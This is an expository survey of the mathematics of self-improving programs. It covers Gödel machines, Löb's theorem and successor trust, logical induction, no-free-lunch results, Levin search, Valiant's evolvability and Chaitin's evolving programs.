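The machine starts with two programs that share its computing time. A problem solver deals with the outside world and may be any ordinary learning algorithm, however poor. A proof searcher looks for improvements to the machine's whole code. What counts as an improvement depends on a utility function, which is typically the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life:

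$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\ \Big|\ s, Env\right].$$

Here *s* is the state of the machine, *Env* is the state of its environment, *t* is the present step, *T* is the machine's last step, $r(\tau)$ is the reward at step $\tau$, and $\mu$ is a probability distribution over what the environment may do. Searching for proofs uses up steps, so the utility function accounts for the time the search takes.

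The searcher works from axioms stored in the machine's own code:

- Hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the machine's memory.
- Initial-state axioms give the text of the machine's starting program, including the proof searcher. This isn't circular, because a program can print its own text.
- Environment axioms describe how the surroundings may respond to the machine's actions. They can be as weak as a set of possible probability distributions.
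- Reward and utility axioms define which inputs count as rewards, what computation and actions cost, and what the machine should maximise.
- Further axioms cover arithmetic, probability and the handling of text.

The searcher runs short programs called proof techniques, which build proofs using a fixed set of instructions. One instruction adds an axiom and another applies a rule of inference. A third records the current contents of part of the memory as a theorem, so the machine can use what it has observed. No instruction can add an invalid step. A technique can also propose a switch program, which would carry out the rewrite.

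The machine runs the switch program only after proving a target theorem of the form

$$u(\text{switch at time } t_1) > u(\text{do not switch at time } t_1).$$

If the machine does not switch, its code stays the same and the proof searcher may find another rewrite later. The proof therefore has to show that switching now is better than continuing to search. The time $t_1$ is slightly in the future because checking the theorem takes time. Once $t_1$ has passed, the machine runs the switch program, which may overwrite everything, including the proof searcher.

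In one of Schmidhuber's examples, repeatedly pressing a lever earns the maximum reward. Suppose that each press takes one step and earns one unit, that nothing else earns anything, and that the problem solver begins with a long period of preparation. A switch program that only presses the lever earns the maximum as soon as it starts, while preparing or searching further earns nothing. Switching now is therefore better than switching later, whatever the searcher might find. The proof is short because it doesn't have to examine the alternatives one by one.

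In this example the machine deletes its own proof searcher and can then only press a lever. Schmidhuber accepts that in some uninteresting environments a machine maximises reward by "becoming dumb". The proof guarantees higher utility, which may not involve greater capability.

### What the optimality theorem guarantees

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem applies to any formalisable utility function and any consistent set of axioms. It states that carrying out a rewrite with a proven target theorem has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce a different rewrite. The proof takes one paragraph because the target theorem already includes this comparison.

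"Global" therefore means best relative to the machine's utility function, axioms and searcher. A far better rewrite may exist that the searcher would not find in the machine's lifetime. The guarantee also requires axioms that are true, or at least lead to no false target theorems, and consistency does not ensure this. For example, an axiom might give the capacity of a robot's fuel tank as ten litres when it is really five. This need not contradict any other axiom, but the robot may prove that a long journey is worthwhile and run out of fuel halfway.

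The utility function covers the rest of the machine's life, so a proof that a rewrite raises utility has to account for every later rewrite it makes possible. The theorem therefore addresses the worry that a rewrite might look good now but lead to harmful ones later. The machine can even change its utility function, but only if the change is an improvement according to the old one.

### The cost of searching for proofs

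The searcher gives every proof technique *w* a probability $P(w)$, which is lower for longer techniques. In phase *i* of the search, it runs every technique whose probability is at least $2^{-i}$ for up to $2^i P(w)$ steps. If technique *w* would find the required proof in *f* steps, the search takes roughly $f/P(w)$ steps in the worst case.

The factor $1/P(w)$ doesn't depend on how hard the theorem is, so by the usual standards of computer science the search is as fast as the best technique. But the factor can be enormous. With two equally likely instructions, a technique of 100 instructions has a probability of $2^{-100}$. Even if the technique needs only 1,000 steps, finding it may take about $10^{33}$ steps, or 40 million years on a computer that performs $10^{18}$ steps per second.

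Schmidhuber hopes the machine will remove such delays by rewriting its searcher. But the machine has to find the first useful rewrite with the original searcher, unless a programmer supplies better techniques at the start.

Writing the axioms is also difficult. Schmidhuber responds to doubts about proofs in an uncertain world by adding the axioms of probability theory, and he notes that researchers already prove theorems about learning in random environments. These theorems usually concern simplified settings. To prove that a new training method will make a language model better at medicine, the machine would need axioms about medical texts, patients and the behaviour of large neural networks, and nobody knows how to write them. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that an agent that is part of its environment faces a further difficulty, because its model of the environment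 has to fit inside that environment.

Schmidhuber has a good reason for wanting proofs despite these drawbacks. If the score is the machine's reward over its whole lifetime, fully testing one program would use up that lifetime and leave no time to apply the result. A proof can predict the result without running the test.

### Improvements that have no proof

A test that accepts a successor only with a valid proof is sound if its axioms are sound. Moser and colleagues show that such a test can't also be complete under their simple score, which is 1 only for programs that output 1 on input 0.

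Let *q* be a program that outputs 1. For any program *M*, let *p* be a program that runs *M* and then outputs 1. If *M* halts, both *p* and *q* score 1, but if *M* never halts, *p* scores 0. So *q* improves on *p* exactly when *M* never halts. A program can list every theorem of a formal system, so it can list every improvement that has a proof in that system. If this list contained every true improvement, a program could search it to eventually confirm every case of a program running forever, which no procedure can do. Like a correct halting detector, the list must miss infinitely many cases.

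When a new program is an improvement under this score but the system cannot prove it, the reason is always that the system cannot prove that the old program fails. It can easily prove that the new program succeeds by running it. A system that starts from a program known to output 0 can therefore prove every improvement on it. Under a more demanding score, such as never giving a wrong answer to any of infinitely many questions, the system may instead be unable to prove that the new program succeeds.

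Schmidhuber discusses the same difficulty in terms of Rice's theorem. He concedes that only improvements that are trivial in the theorem's strict sense may be provably useful. But he argues that the theorem concerns functions with infinitely many inputs, whereas a typical Gödel machine encounters only a limited number of events in its limited lifetime. And many results that are trivial in Rice's sense are far from trivial to the scientists who prove them.

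The reply is right in principle, since a finite number of cases can be checked one by one, but the proofs may still be long. Schmidhuber acknowledges that a realistic machine can't profit from an improvement unless it can prove the benefit within its limits of time and memory. He adds that people can't do much either if no proof exists. But engineers regularly adopt changes because they did well in tests, even though nobody has proved them useful.

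### Löb's theorem

A machine that relies on proofs faces a further problem when its successor will also rely on them, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

Let *S* be a consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and let $\Box A$ stand for "*S* proves *A*". *S* can express $\Box A$ as a statement about numbers, because a proof is a finite string of symbols. *S* is sound if everything it proves is true, that is, if $\Box A \to A$ holds for every statement *A*. By Löb's theorem, if *S* proves $\Box A \to A$, then *S* proves *A*.

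So *S* can prove that it is reliable about a statement only if it can already prove the statement. For example, if *S* cannot prove Goldbach's conjecture, it cannot prove that the conjecture would be true if *S* proved it. When *A* is 0 = 1, $\Box A \to A$ means that *S* is consistent, and the theorem becomes Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

The proof uses three facts about provability:

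- If *S* proves *A*, then *S* proves $\Box A$.
- *S* proves $\Box(A \to B) \to (\Box A \to \Box B)$.
- *S* proves $\Box A \to \Box\Box A$.

It also uses a self-referential sentence *L* that is equivalent to $\Box L \to A$. The argument is as follows:

1. *S* proves $L \to (\Box L \to A)$. By the first two facts, it also proves $\Box L \to (\Box\Box L \to \Box A)$.
2. By the third fact, *S* proves $\Box L \to \Box\Box L$, and therefore $\Box L \to \Box A$.
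3. Suppose that *S* proves $\Box A \to A$. Then it proves $\Box L \to A$, which is equivalent to *L*, so it proves *L*.
4. By the first fact, *S* proves $\Box L$. Together with $\Box L \to A$, this gives a proof of *A*.

The same argument works if the box means "the agent knows that". *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief satisfy the three conditions and become inconsistent once they allow self-referential sentences. In a logic of knowledge, for instance, whatever an agent knows is true, so Löb's argument makes every sentence provable. The paper proposes two weaker logics that avoid this.

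### Why a proof is not enough to trust a successor

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, study agents that approve the construction of similar agents with similar goals, like a pattern of repeating tiles. Suppose that a machine takes an action only if it proves in *S* that the action will achieve some goal, and that its proposed successor follows the same rule. Before starting the successor, the machine has to prove that doing so will achieve the goal. It might reason like this:

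1. The successor will take some action *b*.
2. It will take *b* only if *S* proves that *b* achieves the goal.
3. Therefore *b* achieves the goal.

The last step assumes that if *S* proves the conclusion about *b*, the conclusion is true. The machine usually can't predict which action its successor will choose, since a successor is most useful when it finds actions its designer would not have found. The machine therefore needs this assumption for every action the successor might take. By Löb's theorem, *S* can prove the assumption for an action only if it can already prove the conclusion about that action without it.

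The problem arises even if the second machine is only an assistant that looks for proofs. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, points out that the first machine can't act just on learning that its assistant has proved *A*. It has to obtain the proof and check every line, although it knows the check will succeed. Letting the machine act on "*S* proves *A*" whenever it may act on *A* easily fixes this case. A successor that acts on its own poses a harder problem, because the first machine has to approve all of its future judgements in advance.

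A simple repair is to give the designer a stronger system than the successor. Let $S_0$ be the original system, let $S_1$ be $S_0$ with added axioms stating that $S_0$ is sound, let $S_2$ add the soundness of $S_1$, and so on. A machine that reasons in $S_{10}$ can trust a successor that reasons in $S_9$, which can trust one that reasons in $S_8$. But each generation has weaker axioms than the one before. The tenth successor reasons in $S_0$ and can't approve a successor that also reasons in $S_0$.

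A successor with slightly weaker axioms can still be more capable. It may find proofs a thousand times faster and do better at every practical task. A designer could also start with $S_{1{,}000{,}000}$, which takes only a few more symbols to describe and allows a million generations. The repair rules out an endless chain of successors, but Good's argument requires only enough generations to go far beyond human ability.

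Löb's theorem is also a problem for the Gödel machine. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the small effort. But finding rewrites sooner is useful only if the rewrites are good, and proving in general that they are good seems to require the machine to prove that its own axioms are reliable. The program that presses a lever avoids the problem because it never relies on a later proof. A limited lifetime helps in principle because the machine could check every proof its successor would have time to write, but this could take far more work than the successor would do.

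### Attempts to restore trust

Weaver keeps the requirement for a proof but changes what it must establish. He adds a predicate, "assertible", which means that a statement has a perfect rational justification. His system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible. It avoids Löb's theorem because it has no general rule that assertible statements are true, and because it doesn't assume that every statement about assertibility is either true or false. The machine may act on "*A* is assertible" whenever it may act on *A*. It can therefore act without a proof that the action will achieve the goal, and whoever writes the rule has to accept the step from "assertible" to "true" without proof.

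For successors that act on their own, Weaver gives each machine a level exactly one higher than its successor's. Ordinary whole numbers can't form an endless chain of this kind, because they eventually reach zero. The chain causes no contradiction in the formal system, because any one proof mentions only finitely many levels, but the levels have no definite values. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also have two constructions in which the chain continues forever without falling below a chosen strength. Weaver calls these clever but nonstandard too, and thinks a nonstandard construction is probably unavoidable unless the problem is changed. His more modest alternative is to let the second machine prove theorems but not act. For a self-modifying machine, this would mean protecting part of its code from rewriting.

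Probabilistic reflection replaces certainty about provability with probabilities. Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed it in 2013. Let $P$ assign a probability to every sentence, including sentences about $P$ itself. For any sentence *A* and any fractions *a* and *b*, the principle requires that

$$\text{if } a < P(A) < b, \text{ then } P\big(a < P(A) < b\big) = 1.$$

The agent thus knows its own probabilities to any desired precision, though not exactly. To see why exact knowledge is impossible, let *G* be the sentence "$P(G) < 0.5$". If $P(G)$ were 0.4, the agent would be certain that *G* was true, so $P(G)$ would be 1. If $P(G)$ were 0.6, the agent would be certain that *G* was false, so $P(G)$ would be 0. The only consistent value is 0.5, and the agent must remain unsure whether its probability is very slightly lower. Christiano and colleagues proved that a suitable $P$ exists, but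 no program can compute it.

In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced logical induction, an algorithm that assigns every logical sentence a probability each day. The probability acts as the price of a bet that pays 1 if the sentence is true. The algorithm sets its prices so that no efficiently computable betting strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If it kept pricing a recognisable series of provable sentences at 0.5, a trader could buy the bets on all of them and profit without limit, so the prices of those sentences must eventually approach 1.

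The same pressure applies to bets about the algorithm's own future prices. Roughly, its present probability for a sentence, given that its later probability will be at least 0.9, is also about 0.9 or higher. It comes to rely on its later probabilities without a proof that they are right. But the main guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long the early mistakes last, and the algorithm is far too slow for practical use. The guarantees also concern the same algorithm after more computation, whereas a successor may have a different design.

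Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, note that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning and look for results about agents that maximise expected utility. They study updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning its situation. In one version, the agent starts by choosing a complete policy, which specifies a response to every possible observation. If utility depends only on outward behaviour, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because for every policy that includes self-modification, another produces the same behaviour without it. Demski and colleagues call this result unsatisfying, because the agent makes all its decisions at once and never has to trust a later self whose choices it can't predict.

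Another version chooses each action separately, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It receives \$10 for pressing green both times, \$5 for pressing red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it expects to have pressed red the first time, it will press red again, and it would benefit from a modification that made it press green both times. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent has no reason to modify itself if problems of this kind never arise, but they call one form of this assumption "bold and unjustifiable". Their results are preliminary sketches about whether an agent would keep its present way of deciding, and they don't show how it could recognise a more capable successor.

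### Evidence in place of proof

Nobody appears to have built a full Gödel machine. In 2015, Yampolskiy judged this kind of exhaustive search for provable improvements infeasible in practice and knew of no working software that improved itself recursively. Researchers have since built systems that share the name but don't require proof. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that rewrites its own code and tests the modified versions on programming tasks. The Statistical Gödel Machines of Wu and colleagues accept changes on statistical evidence.

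Schmidhuber's earlier success-story algorithm relied on evidence instead of proofs. In it, a learner modifies itself and periodically checks how quickly it has been earning reward. It undoes modifications that have not been followed by a lasting increase in that rate. Schmidhuber considers the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory, because the older method only measures what has happened so far and does not necessarily favour the best modification. But the older method ran on real computers, and he reports that it solved a complex task in an environment the learner could only partly observe.

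The Gödel machine must prove that switching now is better than searching further. Wu and colleagues' tests compare a candidate only with the current program, so they may accept a small improvement that leads to a dead end. But a system that relies on such tests doesn't have to prove that its successor reasons correctly, so Löb's theorem doesn't stop it from adopting that successor.

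## Mathematical models of search without a designer

Fourteen years after his paper on computability, Turing (1950) proposed in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* to build intelligent machines by trial and selection, without proof that this would work. He estimated that sixty programmers, working steadily for fifty years, might write a program that could pass for a person in conversation, if they never had to throw anything away. He wanted a faster method, so he suggested programming something like a child's mind and then teaching it, instead of programming an adult mind.

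Turing did not expect an experimenter to find a good child machine at the first attempt. The experimenter would teach one machine, see how well it learned, then try another and compare them. Turing likened this process to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution, partly because survival is a slow way to measure advantages. An experimenter who traces a weakness to its cause can also think of a change that might fix it, instead of relying on random changes as evolution does.

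The experimenter has to judge the machines but doesn't have to understand them. Turing expected the teacher to be "very largely ignorant" of what went on inside the machine. Later mathematical models show how far this kind of search can get when the changes are blind and only a score guides it.

### Keeping partial successes

Suppose a program has to find a hidden string of 100 bits. If it guesses complete strings at random, it needs $2^{100}$ tries on average, or about $10^{30}$. At a billion tries per second, that takes about 40 trillion years.

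Now suppose that every guess receives a score, which is the number of correct bits. The program can then do the following:

1. It starts with a random string.
2. It copies the string, flipping each bit with a probability of 1/100.
3. If the copy scores at least as high as the original, the copy replaces it. The program then returns to step 2.

*Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024) gives a short proof that correcting *n* bits this way takes on the order of $n \log n$ tries. The program keeps any copy that corrects one wrong bit and changes nothing else. For each wrong bit, the chance of such a copy is at least $1/(en)$, where *e* is about 2.718. In a 100-bit string, each try therefore removes, on average, at least 1/272 of the remaining errors. A more exact formula in *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018) gives an average of about 1,070 tries for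 a string of this length.

The improvement over guessing depends entirely on the score. If only the complete string scores, all other strings tie, so the program accepts every copy and wanders at random. *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics* (2020) cites a result that the program then needs about $1.58 \times 2^n$ tries for a string of $n$ bits. For 100 bits that is about $2 \times 10^{30}$, slightly worse than guessing, because about 37% of the copies change nothing.

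There are many cases in between. Divide the string into equal blocks, and let the score be the number of blocks that are entirely correct. The program picks a block at random, fills it with random bits, and keeps the change unless the score falls. If every block is wrong at the start, the average number of tries is as follows:

| Bits per block | Number of blocks | Average number of tries |
|---|---|---|
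| 1 | 100 | 1,040 |
| 10 | 10 | 30,000 |
| 20 | 5 | 12 million |
| 50 | 2 | $3.4 \times 10^{15}$ |
| 100 | 1 | $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ |

The search can make progress without a reward for every correct bit. It can get ten bits right by chance, since a computer can easily make thirty thousand tries, and even the 20-bit blocks are manageable. But it can't make progress if the next rewarded step is too large to find by chance.

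### No free lunch

Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all search methods, including blind guessing, perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. A problem here is a table that gives every candidate a score. They compared methods by how many different candidates each has to try, ignoring computing time.

Suppose three candidates, A, B and C, each score 0 or 1, and the eight possible tables of scores are equally likely. If a method tries A and finds that it scores 1, four tables remain. B scores 1 in two of them, and so does C, so it makes no difference which one the method tries next. In the same way, if every table for 100-bit strings is equally likely, a high score for one string is no reason to expect high scores for similar strings. A method that moves towards low scores will, on average, find high ones just as quickly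 as one that moves towards high scores.

If "more capable" meant a better average over all possible problems, no search program could have a more capable successor. But that average includes mostly problems that nobody could state, and any scoring rule that a person can write down is a rare exception. For example, there are $2^{2^{100}}$ tables that give each 100-bit string a score of 0 or 1. Almost all of them have a Kolmogorov complexity of about $10^{30}$ bits, so no computer could store them, even in compressed form.

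*Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (2017) similarly replies that biological evolution almost certainly exploits structure in the problems it faces. If fitness had no pattern, a child with one new mutation would be no more likely to survive than an organism with random DNA.

The reply is right, but it doesn't show that any particular method will work. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, stresses that a method's performance depends on how well it is aligned with the problems it is applied to. A simple pattern can also mislead a search. For example, if the score is the number of *wrong* bits, except that the hidden string itself gets the highest score, the mutating program soon reaches the string in which every bit is wrong. It can then reach the target only by flipping all 100 bits at once. The chance of that is $10^{-200}$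 per try, so blind guessing would be far faster.

Keeping small improvements therefore works only if small changes often lead to better candidates. Experiments are needed to find out whether this is true of AI systems, since the theorem doesn't settle it.

Wolpert also compares two scientists, one who always chooses the learning method that did best on held-out data and one who always chooses the method that did worst. Averaged over all possible problems, they do equally well on new cases. Wolpert finds it hard to imagine a scientist who would prefer the second policy, but the first still relies on an assumption about which problems occur. Similarly, a successor's results on acceptance tests are evidence about its future work only because its future tasks have something in common with the test tasks.

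### Whether the score contains the answer

In *Conservation of Information in Search* (2009), William Dembski and Robert Marks argue that a search succeeds because of information the programmer put in. Dembski, like Ewert, supports intelligent design. He and Marks measure the programmer's contribution by comparing the search with blind guessing. If guessing succeeds with probability *p* and the search with probability *q*, the "active information" is $\log_2(q/p)$ bits.

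Their example is a lock with five wheels, each numbered from 0 to 9. Eight different guesses have an 8 in 100,000 chance of opening it. Somebody who knows that all five digits are even has only 3,125 possible combinations, so the chance rises to 8 in 3,125. This is 32 times as high, and since 32 is 2⁵, the knowledge provides five bits of active information.

Dembski and Marks also analyse a version of the search for a hidden string that flips exactly one random bit at a time. If *s* of the 100 bits are wrong, the next improvement takes 100/*s* tries on average. Starting with every bit wrong, the total is

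$$100\left(\frac{1}{100}+\frac{1}{99}+\dots+\frac{1}{1}\right) \approx 519.$$

The first 50 corrections take about 69 tries, while the last one takes 100. The search gains 100 bits in total. Dembski and Marks conclude that it is inappropriate to describe evolutionary algorithms as creating new information, because knowledge of each candidate's fitness comes from outside the search.

A program that counts the correct bits in a guess at a hidden string normally has to contain that string, so the search only copies, slowly, what the scoring routine already has. Turing noticed a related limit on teaching by reward and punishment. Without some other channel, a pupil can't receive more bits of information than the number of rewards and punishments, so a search that receives only yes-or-no verdicts needs about 100 of them to learn 100 unknown bits.

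Many scoring routines don't contain the answer they are used to find. Suppose a salesman wants the shortest round trip through 30 cities. There are about $4 \times 10^{30}$ possible trips, more than the number of 100-bit strings. The routine scores a trip by adding up 30 distances, so its programmer needs a table of distances but doesn't need to know which trip is best. If distances are the same in both directions, reversing a section of the trip changes only two of its 30 legs, so similar trips often have similar lengths. A program that keeps such changes when they shorten the trip can quickly find a much shorter trip than its first one, although it may get stuck before it finds the shortest.

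By Dembski and Marks's measure, this search has active information too. But the programmer supplied only the distances and a general fact about trips. The shortest trip follows from the distances, as perfect chess follows from the rules, but the programmer couldn't work it out. Active information measures how much better a search does than blind guessing, so its presence doesn't show that anybody knew the answer, or that whoever built the search was more capable than what it found.

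In *The Search for a Search* (2010), Dembski and Marks take the objection one step further back and ask where the assistance that makes a search succeed comes from. ID The Future's *Applying Information Conservation to Biological Origins* (2026) summarises Dembski's view that a search redistributes information from existing sources. In AI research, these sources are often easy to name. People choose the tasks, and running a program shows whether it passes its tests. Good's chain doesn't require each machine to generate its information from nothing, so that information can come from any source.

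The question for biology is then why nature has the regularities that evolution exploits. The theorems about search don't address this. *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems* (Häggström, 2005) examined the assumptions behind Dembski's earlier use of the no-free-lunch theorems against Darwin and found the argument irrelevant to evolutionary biology.

### Levin's universal search

If answers are easy to check, a very short program can match the running time of the best possible solver to within a constant factor that depends on the solver's length. Leonid Levin described the method in 1973. It runs all programs in parallel and gives a program of *l* bits a share of $2^{-l}$ of the computing time. No program is the beginning of another, so the shares add up to no more than the whole. The search checks each answer the programs produce and stops at the first correct one.

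Suppose the best solver is 40 bits long and takes *t* steps, including the time to check its answer. The search gives this solver one step in every $2^{40}$, so the search finishes within about $2^{40}t$ steps. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) gives the general bound as $2^{l}t$, where *l* is the solver's length in bits.

The factor $2^{40}$ is about $10^{12}$, so if the solver takes one second, the search may take 35,000 years on the same computer. Five typed characters take up 40 bits, and each further bit doubles the factor.

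But, as in the Gödel machine's search for proofs, the factor doesn't grow with the problem. Suppose the 40-bit solver needs $n^2$ steps for a puzzle of size *n*, whereas trying every possible answer takes $2^n$. For *n* = 100, Levin's search needs about $10^{16}$ steps, and trying every answer needs about $10^{30}$. A computer that performs $10^{18}$ steps per second would finish the first in a hundredth of a second and the second in 40,000 years. Levin's search has no built-in knowledge of the solver. If a fast general method for NP-hard puzzles exists, Levin's search already finds their solutions quickly, apart from a constant factor, even though nobody knows the method.

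The search checks only whether a program's answer is good, so a program that solved one puzzle may fail on the next. Hutter points out in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* that the method is effective only if answers can be checked quickly. It would be of little use for finding a program that gives good advice about events twenty years away.

Learning from earlier successes can shrink the factor. In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber describes a version that adjusts the programs' probabilities after solving a problem and uses the new probabilities for the next one. If experience raises the probability of a useful program from $2^{-40}$ to $2^{-20}$, the factor falls from about a trillion to about a million. This is a modest kind of self-improvement. Each search is optimal, up to a constant factor, for its starting probabilities, but Schmidhuber notes that the adjustments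 are not necessarily the best ones.

Hutter describes another method in *An effective Procedure for Speeding up Algorithms*. His algorithm also searches for proofs that programs are correct and fast. For any formally defined problem, it eventually takes at most about five times as long as the fastest program whose correctness and speed can be proved. The algorithm starts with a fixed delay, which may be enormous.

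The same paper cites a theorem by Manuel Blum that some problems have no fastest program. Every program that solves such a problem has a much faster successor, although no program can generate the whole series. Problems with easily checked answers can't have speed-ups this large, because Levin's search is at most a constant factor slower than any program that solves them. Smaller speed-ups may still go on forever. In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, Levin (2022) poses the open problem of whether every program that colours networks with three colours, so that linked points always differ, could be made ten times faster on infinitely many networks.

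### Which functions can evolve

Levin's search tries programs without building on partial successes. In *Evolvability*, Valiant (2009) asks what selection can achieve by building on them, given a realistic population size and amount of time.

In Leslie Valiant's model, an organism has a circuit *r* that responds to *n* conditions, such as the presence or absence of *n* proteins. Each condition has the value +1 or −1, and so does the response. An ideal function *f* gives the best response to every combination *x*. If $D(x)$ is the probability of meeting the combination *x*, the performance of the circuit is

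$$\sum_x f(x)\,r(x)\,D(x),$$

which is the proportion of right responses minus the proportion of wrong ones. It ranges from −1 to 1.

In each generation, selection compares a limited number of variants by their performance on a limited number of experiences. A class of functions is evolvable if, from any starting circuit, this process reliably gets close to any ideal function *f* in the class. The numbers of variants, experiences and generations may grow no faster than some fixed power of *n* and of the accuracy required. Selection depends only on each variant's total performance, not on which responses were wrong, so no one in the model has to know *f*.

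Valiant proves that monotone conjunctions are evolvable if all combinations of conditions are equally likely. A monotone conjunction responds "yes" when every condition in some set holds. Suppose the ideal response is "yes" exactly when conditions 1 and 4 hold. A circuit that always responds "yes" is right a quarter of the time and has a performance of −0.5. A circuit that checks only condition 1 is right three quarters of the time and scores 0.5. Adding condition 4 raises the score to 1. Each step adds, removes or swaps one condition. With $n$ conditions there are only about $n^2$ such changes, so a population can try them all.

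Parity functions are not evolvable under the same distribution. A parity function outputs "yes" when an odd number of the conditions in some set hold. Two parity functions with different sets agree on exactly half of all combinations, so a circuit with 99 of 100 conditions right has a performance of 0, the same as one with randomly chosen conditions. With 100 conditions there are $2^{100}$ possible sets, and the search is like looking for a hidden string when only the complete string scores. Valiant's result is more general: for every way of representing and mutating the circuits, either the population or the number of generations has to grow exponentially.

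Yet parity functions are easy to learn from individual examples. Each example gives an equation showing whether an odd or even number of the unknown conditions hold in that case. A little over 100 equations are usually enough to identify the conditions, and a computer can solve them almost instantly. The limit on evolutionary search therefore comes from reducing all the examples to one total. A designer who can examine individual failures avoids this limit, which supports Turing's hope that an experimenter would be faster than evolution.

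Vitaly Feldman later showed that the functions that can evolve are, within polynomial limits, the same as those a learner can find by asking only how closely various functions agree with the target, as *Distribution-Independent Evolvability of Linear Threshold Functions* (2011) explains. The scoring rule also affects which functions can evolve. Conjunctions can evolve under every distribution of conditions if circuits may give graded responses and the penalty is the square of the error.

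Valiant suggests that complex mechanisms evolve in stages. In each stage, evolution moves toward a target that earlier stages have made evolvable, much as a 100-bit string is easy to find one ten-bit block at a time. The theory doesn't guarantee that suitable stages exist for any given mechanism. *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm* (Fidalgo and Ye, 2025), which simulates the theory on six classes of functions, reports that it has had little experimental testing.

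### Chaitin's evolving programs

Valiant's circuits evolve towards a fixed target. *To a Mathematical Theory of Evolution and Biological Creativity* (Chaitin, 2010) models organisms as arbitrary programs, with no highest fitness score. Each program computes a whole number, and a larger number means higher fitness. The model has only one organism at a time, and a mutant replaces it if the mutant is fitter.

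A mutation is itself a program, which reads the current organism and prints a new one. A mutation of *n* bits has a probability of $2^{-n}$, so simple changes are common even if they rewrite the whole organism. Chaitin measures progress by the busy beaver number BB(*N*), the largest that any program of up to *N* bits can compute, which outgrows every computable function. He compares the number of mutations needed to reach it in three cases:

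| How the mutations arise | Growth with *N* | For *N* = 100, ignoring constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Random, each starting from scratch | $2^N$ | $10^{30}$ |
| Random, building on earlier successes | roughly $N^2$ | 10,000 |
| Chosen by Chaitin in the best order he found | *N* | 100 |

The first case relies on a single lucky mutation that ignores the current organism and prints the best program of *N* bits. The other two use the halting probability Ω, which is the sum of $2^{-l}$ over all halting programs, where *l* is the length of the program. Its first *N* binary digits are as useful as a count of the halting programs. Someone who knew them could run all programs in parallel until the sum for those that had halted reached the value given by these digits. Any program of up to *N* bits that was still running would never halt.

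Each organism in Chaitin's model is a program containing an estimate below Ω, the probability that a random self-delimiting program halts. The organism runs all such programs in parallel, adding $2^{-n}$ to a total whenever an $n$-bit program halts. When the total reaches the estimate, the organism outputs the number of programs that have halted. An estimate closer to Ω takes longer to reach and gives a larger output, which counts as higher fitness. The *k*th mutation adds $2^{-k}$ to the estimate. If the new estimate is still below Ω, the mutant halts and is fitter, but if it is above Ω, the mutant runs forever because the total can't reach it.

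Suppose, to simplify, that Ω is 0.40 and the first estimate is 0. Adding 1/2 exceeds Ω, so that mutant fails. Adding 1/4 succeeds, and adding 1/8 brings the estimate to 0.375. Adding 1/16 would give 0.4375, which fails. After four mutations, the estimate matches the first four binary digits of Ω, 0.0110. *N* well-chosen mutations therefore give *N* digits, and a number about the size of BB(*N*).

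Random mutations take longer because they don't arrive in order. The *k*th mutation has to contain the number *k*, which takes about $\log_2 k$ bits, so it turns up roughly once in every *k* tries. Waiting for the mutations one after another therefore takes about 1 + 2 + … + *N* tries, or roughly $N^2/2$. Allowing for the extra bits that mark where each number ends, *Emergence and algorithmic information dynamics of systems and observers* (2021) gives the rate as $N^2(\log N)^2$. Chaitin had left open the possibility that random evolution could be as fast as his chosen order.

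No computer can run this process, because it requires discarding every mutant that never halts and every mutation that never finishes printing a mutant. Chaitin assumes an oracle for this, an imaginary device that can tell whether any program halts. He acknowledges that evolution in his model can reach the values of an uncomputable function only because of the oracle. In the example, the random mutations only determine which questions the oracle is asked, and each answer supplies one binary digit of Ω.

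An essay in Inference describes this field as "programming without a programmer". That description fits the mutations, but the model also assumes a perfect acceptance test, and Moser and colleagues show that no program can perform one. The model shows that blind variation can make rapid progress if improvements are always recognized correctly and without any computation. It can't show that an AI system could improve at this rate.

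### Giving mutants a time limit

A time limit removes the need for an oracle. Suppose every mutation and every mutant gets *T* steps to finish, and the search discards any that don't. An ordinary computer can run this search, and it will never adopt a program that doesn't halt. But it will also discard slow mutants that would eventually have printed a larger number. The time limit also limits how far the search can progress, because if a program writes at most one digit per step, it can't print a number with more than *T* digits. A short program that prints a row of nines already comes close to that maximum.

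Raising the limit as the search goes on removes the ceiling but doesn't restore Chaitin's rate. If a program can calculate the limit for each stage, it can also calculate a number that no organism could have exceeded by then. BB(*N*) outgrows any bound that a program can calculate, so the search falls further and further behind. *Algorithmically probable mutations reproduce aspects of evolution* (2017) cites an earlier, related proof by its authors that no decidable system with computable dynamics can have open-ended evolution, as they formally define it.

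Chaitin's mutations may keep some of their benefit in practice. *Emergence and algorithmic information dynamics of systems and observers* describes experiments in which mutations drawn from simple programs led to faster adaptation than changes to single bits chosen uniformly at random.

If the score is subject to the same time limit, discarding slow mutants loses nothing, because a late answer would score zero.

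## Cases where a less capable source produced something more capable

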